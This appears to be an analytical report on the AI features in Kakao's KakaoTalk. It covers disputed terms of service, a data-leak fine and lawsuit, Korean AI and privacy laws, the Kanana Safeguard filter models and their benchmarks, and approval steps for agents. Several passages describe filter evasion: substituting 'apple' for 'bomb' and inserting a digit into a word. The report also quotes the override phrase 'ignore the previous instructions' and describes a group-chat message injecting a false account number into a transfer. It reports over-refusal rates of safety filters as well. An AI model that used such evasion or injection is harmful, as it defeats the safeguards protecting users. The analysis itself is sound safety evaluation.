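| Turning off the location, profile and delivery-address permissions stops the collection | Turning them off does not reject the new terms | Users lose conveniences such as Kakao Map, birthday reminders and saved addresses for gifts |

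The rumours confused agreeing to a contract with consenting to data collection. Kakao can treat silence as acceptance of new terms, but it says this does not allow it to collect data for which the Personal Information Protection Act requires consent. Some users were advised to turn off the three permissions, but this had no effect on the new terms. Others were told to delete their accounts, a drastic response to a false claim.

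The original complaint in December was more reasonable. A person who rejected the terms could lose their contract with Kakao, though reports differ on whether the clause let Kakao end it or told users that they could end it themselves. The seven-day clause may be standard wording for a shopping site, but it feels different in an app that people can't easily leave.

On 11 February Kakao denied the rumours and said it would remove the sentence about mechanically analysing and summarising usage records for recommendations and advertising. The Asia Business Daily's *If You Don't Refuse by the 11th, You Can't Use KakaoTalk* quotes a representative as saying Kakao would delete any wording that could cause misunderstanding. Kakao kept the wording on AI services and the labelling of their output, and planned to introduce the corrected terms on 21 February.

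Deleting the sentence probably changed less than it seemed to. If Kakao's right to analyse usage records comes from its privacy policy and earlier consents, as it said in December, it still has that right. In its answer to the second rumour, Kakao also said that its AI services rely on usage records and patterns, so a promise that conversations stay on the phone doesn't mean that Kakao collects nothing about people who use Kanana in KakaoTalk. The reports don't define these records or indicate that they include the text of messages.

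### The open-chat leak

Kakao was asking for trust while it contested a privacy fine. In 2023, media reported that people were illegally trading the personal information of users of KakaoTalk's open chats, which strangers can join. The PIPC investigated, found that about 65,000 records had leaked, and in May 2024 fined Kakao 15.1 billion won, or about $11.1 million. 김 (2024), in *Kakao fined $11.1 million for 2023 data breach*, called it the highest penalty the regulator had imposed on a domestic company.

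Kakao sued in November 2024 and lost on 15 January 2026, three weeks before the disputed terms took effect. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'*, the database for sale linked mobile phone numbers and profile names to the open chats people had joined, so a buyer could identify people in supposedly anonymous rooms. The Seoul Administrative Court ruled that this was a leak and that Kakao had broken the law by not reporting it to the authorities and users.

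The court also pointed out that, from 5 August 2020, Kakao applied encryption only to newly created open chats. It concluded that Kakao knew or should have known of the risk but took no further corrective action.

Kakao filed an appeal five days after the judgment. At the first hearing on 3 September, it argued that nothing had leaked from its systems, because hackers had created the identifying information by combining separate identifiers outside its control. According to *Kakao takes 'no leak' argument to South Korea's high court* (Lee, 2026), the PIPC answered that whether information has leaked does not depend on the technical route by which it reached a third party. *'개인정보 유출' 카카오 151억 과징금 불복 항소심 시작* (박, 2026) reported that the two sides also disputed whether Kakao's security measures were adequate. As of 5 December, there was no report of a ruling.

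The argument matters for Kakao's AI because the company's hybrid design depends on removing personal information before a question leaves the phone. The open-chat case shows that this can achieve little if somebody can combine the remaining details. A district, a workplace and a medical appointment might together identify Minji, even if none of them would alone. If Kakao wins on the ground that it is not responsible for what others combine, users would have less protection against this risk.

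IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes a January 2025 decision against Kakao Pay, the group's payment company, which had sent the data of 40 million users to the Chinese company Alipay without notice or consent. The fines came to 8.3 billion won. The case did not involve KakaoTalk messages, but users who see the Kakao name on both apps may not make that distinction.

The PIPC can now in some cases fine a company up to 10% of its total revenue, up from 3%, under an earlier amendment to the privacy act, most of which took effect on 11 September 2026. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea* says these cases include violations that affect at least 10 million people and failure to obey a corrective order. The open-chat leak affected far fewer people than that, but a violation in an AI feature that ran across KakaoTalk could easily affect 10 million.

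### What the AI laws change

The AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service runs on generative or "high-impact" AI. Kakao must therefore tell Junho that Kanana Summary and the assistant use AI. Because the duty concerns the technology, a notice that says "this feature uses AI" can satisfy it without explaining which messages the feature reads or where they go. Such a notice is also not a request for consent. It is unclear whether Minji, who most needs the notice, counts as a "user" of an assistant that Junho turned on.

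A privacy act amendment that the National Assembly passed on 20 August 2026 could have a larger effect on chat data. At present, developers without separate consent or another lawful basis generally have to use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers, or anonymised data, which should not be traceable to a person. The amendment lets them use lawfully collected personal information in its original form under special provisions for AI development.

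The PIPC's press release, in its unofficial English translation, gives two grounds for this. The first is that using pseudonymised or anonymised data would make the development difficult or substantially limit it. The second is that the development is in the public interest and needs the personal information. On this wording, either ground is enough. A company building a commercial assistant could plausibly argue that chats lose much of their value without names and relationships, but would find it harder to show a public interest. However, the press release's subheading describes the new legal basis as one for AI development "in the public interest", which suggests a narrower rule. The PIPC still has to write the detailed regulations.

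Kakao already holds an enormous number of conversations that it lawfully collected to deliver them. If the broader reading is correct, it could ask the PIPC for permission to train on some of them without asking Minji again. It would have to strengthen its privacy measures and disclose the practice in its privacy policy. It would also have to assess the risks if the data included sensitive details, as private chats almost always do. Laws on the secrecy of communications would still apply. Kakao has not announced such a plan, and it says it used no user data to train the small models it released in July 2026.

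The PIPC also intends to speed up reviews of AI technologies that are technically identical or similar to ones it has already examined. Its first decision on private messages would therefore affect later reviews of similar technologies at other companies. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no earlier than 20 February 2027. From then on, Minji might learn that a company was training on her messages from a change in its privacy policy rather than from a consent screen.

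## Judging the safeguards on what the AI says and does

Even if Minji and her friends had agreed to every feature, an assistant could still give one of them a harmful answer or send money to the wrong account. Kakao has published a fair amount about how it checks answers, but much less about how it will check actions, most of which are not yet available.

### The filter promised for the Kanana app

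Kakao told the PIPC that the Kanana app would contain an extra AI model as a safety device. According to the Asia Business Daily, the system would block the response if a user tried to extract someone else's personal information with leading questions. It would also review the assistant's answers automatically, to avoid exposing other people's phone numbers or email addresses. The second check matters because an answer can reveal personal information that the user wasn't looking for. If Junho asked Kana to list everything the group had arranged for Saturday, the list might include the mobile number of someone's sister who had offered to drive.

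Such a filter is hard to get right in a group chat, where people often share details so that others will use them. Minji posted her account number because she wanted to be paid. A filter that hid the number from Junho would make the assistant useless for an ordinary task, but one that showed it to him would need some way to distinguish it from a number posted by mistake. Kakao has not published the rule it used or how often the filter failed, and nobody outside the company can test it now that the app has closed.

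### How Kanana Safeguard works

On 27 May 2025, 19 days after the app opened, Kakao released three safeguard models, which check requests or answers for harmful content (Kakao, 2025). Anyone can download, modify and use them commercially.

- **Kanana Safeguard** has 8 billion parameters and checks both requests and AI answers. It looks for hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and misinformation.
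- **Kanana Safeguard-Siren** also has 8 billion parameters but checks only requests. It looks for adult content, questions that need professional advice, personal information and intellectual property problems.
- **Kanana Safeguard-Prompt** looks for attempts to manipulate the AI, such as "ignore the previous instructions". It is probably the 2.1-billion-parameter model that Kakao mentions, since the other two are larger.

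Each model reads the text and outputs a single token, which means either "safe" or "unsafe" plus a category. This takes much less time and computing power than having a model write out its reasoning. If a user asks how to steal a friend's belongings, Kanana Safeguard should label the request as crime. The exchange counts as safe if the assistant refuses and unsafe if it gives tips. The service that runs the model then decides whether to block the text, show a warning or do something else.

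Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* explains why a service should check both the user's message and the AI's answer. A user can tell the AI to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb", and the answer will look harmless. Simple word filters are even easier to beat, because putting a digit in the middle of the Korean word for bomb got past them.

Kakao also warns that a "safe" label means only that the text fits none of the listed categories. For example, a message from the assistant telling Minji about her own surprise party would probably pass all three models.

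### What the scores mean

Kakao's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags). A perfect score is 1. *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary of the model by the hosting company Featherless AI, gives an F1 of 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test set. Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* gives 0.926 for Siren, compared with 0.862 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.692 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. No score for Safeguard-Prompt could be found.

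Kakao built the test set itself and sorted the items into four levels, from cases the model must pass to long, complicated or error-filled sentences. It also made most of the training data, so the test probably resembles what the models learned from. The main model did worse when outsiders tested it on other data.

MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* (2026) compared Kanana Safeguard with several other models on Korean translations of public tests and on MarkrAI's own Korean test for false alarms. MarkrAI's rival safeguard model came first in every column of the results table, so the company's choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Mozilla.ai has no rival model to promote, but the tests reported on its documentation page, *Kanana Safeguard*, are in English, and Kakao trained the model mainly for Korean.

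| Test of Kanana Safeguard 8B | Tester | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | Kakao | Korean | F1 0.946 |
| WildGuardMix, requests | MarkrAI | Korean translation | F1 0.804 |
| WildGuardMix, answers | MarkrAI | Korean translation | F1 0.800 |
| WildJailbreak | MarkrAI | Korean translation | F1 0.766 |
| K-OverRefusal | MarkrAI | Korean | F1 0.745 |
| WildGuardMix | Mozilla.ai | English | F1 0.863 |
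| XSTest, harmless requests | Mozilla.ai | English | 49% wrongly flagged |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests | Mozilla.ai | English | 59% wrongly flagged |

The last two tests, on which the model did badly, deliberately contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model would flag far fewer ordinary messages. Translation may also explain part of the gap between Kakao's score and MarkrAI's. Kakao found that machine translation changed the meaning of some attack prompts so much that their labels were no longer correct.

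False alarms are a problem in Korean too. MarkrAI reports that its own model wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe prompts in K-OverRefusal and that the next best model flagged 31.4%. If Kanana Safeguard was in that comparison, it must have flagged at least 31.4%.

### A false alarm and a miss in a family chat

Suppose a daughter asks the assistant in her family's group chat where to find good *mayak gimbap*, literally "drug gimbap", a rice roll so tasty that people call it addictive. MarkrAI gives this phrase as an example of what Korean safeguard models often misclassify. If the model flags it as crime, the assistant refuses to recommend a snack bar. The refusal is only annoying, but the mistake is more serious if the service also warns her parents that she has been asking about drugs.

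Missing a real danger could be much worse. Her brother might write that everyone would be better off without him, then ask the assistant ten minutes later about his grandmother's sleeping pills. On its own, the second message looks like an ordinary medical question. According to Featherless AI, Kanana Safeguard does not support context across several turns, so it could miss the connection even though it has a category for self-harm. Siren might flag the question as a request for professional advice, and the assistant would then tell him to ask a pharmacist when it should be responding to a possible suicide risk.

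Even an excellent score can mean mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that Kakao's test set was half harmful and half safe, and that the model's precision and recall were both 0.946. It would then miss 5.4% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5.4% of safe ones. If the family makes 1,000 requests and five are harmful, the model catches about 4.7 of those five and flags:

995 × 0.054 ≈ 54 harmless requests

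More than nine in ten alarms would be false. Kakao has not published the mix in its test set, so these numbers are only an illustration, but any service that checks mostly harmless messages has this problem.

Kakao decided that blocking a normal request was worse than missing an attack, so it tuned Safeguard-Prompt at launch to give fewer false alarms. It justified this by saying that another model would check the answer anyway.

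### Which products use these models

Kakao has confirmed using Kanana Safeguard in one service inside KakaoTalk, the AI National Secretary, a government-services agent whose pilot it launched with the Ministry of the Interior and Safety in March 2026. Kakao (2026) says that the safeguard filters harmful content there.

There is no such confirmation for the products most people use. At a festival in Seoul that September, Kakao (2025) showed Kanana Safeguard in one zone and Kanana Summary, Kanana in KakaoTalk and ChatGPT in another, without connecting them. The company also didn't name the model behind the Kanana app's filter. Siren's personal information category matches part of what the filter does, but Siren doesn't check answers, so the app would have needed something else to check them.

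Kanana in KakaoTalk also has a practical obstacle, because its model runs on the phone. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter safeguard would take about 4 gigabytes, roughly six times as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Kakao published for small devices. Kakao could run a smaller safeguard on the phone or rely on the assistant's training to avoid harmful answers.

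Kakao has tested how safely its small models behave on their own. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, the 1.3-billion and 3-billion-parameter models both scored 0.70 on AssurAI, a set of 9,560 Korean test items. Google's Gemma models of similar size scored 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.58 and 0.62. Kakao ran the test itself, using a benchmark it helped develop and an AI model to mark the answers. Its 0.02 lead over the smaller Gemma model is too small to mean much.

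### Younger users and companions

Age limits and parental consent rules are unconfirmed for all of these products. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT for Kakao gives no minimum age. According to the page, the button appears in the latest Korean version of KakaoTalk for users who registered with a Korean phone number, which many children have. South Korea's privacy act requires a parent's consent when a company relies on consent to process the data of a child under 14, so Kakao needs a way to identify these children.

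Siren could help with part of this, because its adult content category covers subjects such as alcohol, tobacco and gambling. But the model checks only the request, so it should flag the same question whether the user is 12 or 42. The service then has to determine the user's age.

It is also unconfirmed what Kakao has said about users becoming dependent on an assistant whose personality they chose, such as "like a teenager". That option disappeared when the Kanana app did, but companion-style use may return with Kanana Space. 정 reports that users will be able to have everyday conversations with Ryan the lion, and that Kakao plans to add other characters. A familiar cartoon character makes an assistant easier for everyone to use and is also likely to appeal to children.

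None of the categories in Kanana Safeguard or Siren covers dependence. A lonely child could talk to Ryan for three hours every night, and each message could pass as safe. To notice this, Kakao would have to track how people use the assistant over weeks, which means collecting more data about children. Daily time limits for young users would be less intrusive.

### From suggestions to actions

A bad suggestion does little damage if Junho ignores it. The risk grows as the assistant does more of the work itself:

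| Product | What the AI does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana in KakaoTalk | Suggests calendar entries, bookings or purchases unasked | Decides whether to accept |
| Kakao Tools | Searches Kakao's services and returns results with links | Completes the booking or purchase in Kakao's service |
| AI National Secretary (pilot) | Issues certificates and reserves public facilities from the chat | Makes the request and, for certificates, authenticates |
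| Kanana Space (planned) | Sends messages; later also orders, books and transfers money | Checks and approves messages and payments |
| Kanvas (planned) | Runs agents on a PC, including on a schedule | Sets limits and confirms important steps |

The government pilot shows that Kakao already has an agent that can complete tasks. It covers more than 100 types of certificate and over 1,200 public facilities, and Kakao says it handles a reservation from search to booking "in one step". But a transfer to the wrong person is harder to correct than a mistaken booking for a badminton court.

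Kakao's example of ordering bottled water shows where approval would come in. The steps below follow 정's account of the example:

1. The family mentions in a chat that there is no water at home.
2. The user tells Kanana Space to order some.
3. The assistant picks a brand from an earlier order.
4. It applies any available coupon and prepares the order and payment.
5. **The user checks the order and approves the payment.**
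6. Kakao's shopping service takes the money and sends the water.

The request in step 2 starts the process, but the user hasn't yet seen a product or a price. Approval comes only in step 5. Lee reports that Kakao's head of design, Kim Dae-nyeon, promised that people would have the last word on important actions, such as payments and outgoing messages.

Financial News describes the same example differently, saying the assistant picks the cheapest of the products the user has bought before, then orders and pays automatically. Kim Dae-nyeon's direct statement is the better evidence, and "automatically" may mean only that the user doesn't have to fill in any forms. But this is a planned feature, and Kakao could still change it, for instance by letting people skip approval for small purchases.

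It is also unclear what else counts as an important action. Kanana Space will be able to change KakaoTalk settings, and a wrong change to a privacy setting could matter more than ordering the wrong bottle of water.

### What approval catches and what it misses

Approval works well for catching mistakes that the user can see on the screen. If the assistant orders 20 packs instead of two, or sends them to an old address, an attentive person will notice. This depends on Kakao clearly showing the quantity, price and address along with the approval button.

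A misread conversation is harder to catch. Suppose the mother writes that the water has run out, the father replies that he'll buy some on the way home, and the son, who has read only the first message, asks the assistant to order more. The approval screen shows the right brand at the right price, so he approves the order, and the family ends up with twice as much water as it needs. Kakao could reduce such errors by showing the messages the order is based on, including any later reply that might change it.

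Approving orders can also become routine. Someone who has approved 50 correct orders will probably only glance at the next one, and people will stop reading the requests if there are too many. Kakao could ask for approval less often, but if it asks too rarely, people will miss orders they needed to check. A sensible compromise would be to ask for more attention when something is unusual, such as a new recipient or a much larger amount.

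Somebody might also try to deceive the assistant. A message in a group chat could contain an instruction meant for the AI, such as "use this new account number for the deposit". Kakao designed Safeguard-Prompt mainly to check what the user types, but this attack comes from somebody else's message. Kakao tolerates missed attacks because a second model may notice a harmful answer. That reason is weaker for an agent, because "I have prepared the transfer to Minji" looks harmless even if the account belongs to a thief. Junho's best protection would be to check the account holder's name before he approves the transfer.

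문 (2026) reports in *AI가 결제·송금하는 시대 온다* that Jang Jeong-su, a deputy governor of the Bank of Korea, also called in November for a review of payment safeguards as AI agents begin to take part in small payments.

Kanvas depends more on permission given in advance, since users won't want to approve every step of a scheduled task. Users will set limits for each agent. Chung told Lee that every agent would have its own browser, which keeps its access information separate from that of other agents. This should limit the damage from a faulty agent, but it can't prevent mistakes within the user's limits.

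### Who checks Kakao

Kakao published an Algorithm Ethics Charter in 2018 and set up a Technology Ethics Committee for itself and its main affiliates in 2022. It later added user autonomy to the charter and wrote guidelines for responsible AI. In July 2026 it announced an external panel of seven experts (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). The members include Kim Myung-ju, who directs South Korea's AI safety institute, and Jeong Byung-soo of UNICEF, whose experience could help answer the open questions about children.

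The panel advises one of Kakao's own subcommittees. Kakao says it will reflect the advice in its internal policies and make the panel's activities public, but it has not said that the panel can delay or stop a product. If Kakao published the advice and its response, outsiders could judge how much influence the panel has.

At Kakao's October conference, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads the company's AI safety work, described a system to detect, assess and respond to the risks of AI agents, and said Kakao would soon build technical measures for this into its services, 박 reported. According to 정, the planned safety platform should keep both an agent's plan and its actions within what the user agreed to. That is the right goal, and it covers more than a final payment screen does. But software can only enforce an agreement that is specific enough to check. An instruction like "Order water" leaves the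 price, brand and quantity open, so Kakao will have to decide how much the assistant may assume.

Kakao also plans to test every AI model before releasing it to the public, and to extend its tests to agents. 유 reported in October that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were adding outside evaluations, and that Kakao and its rival Naver were expanding their safety management in the same direction. The outside results from MarkrAI and Mozilla.ai cover a safeguard model on its own, so they don't show how often a finished assistant in KakaoTalk gives a harmful answer or prepares the wrong action. It is also unconfirmed whether any of these products has been involved in a documented safety incident.
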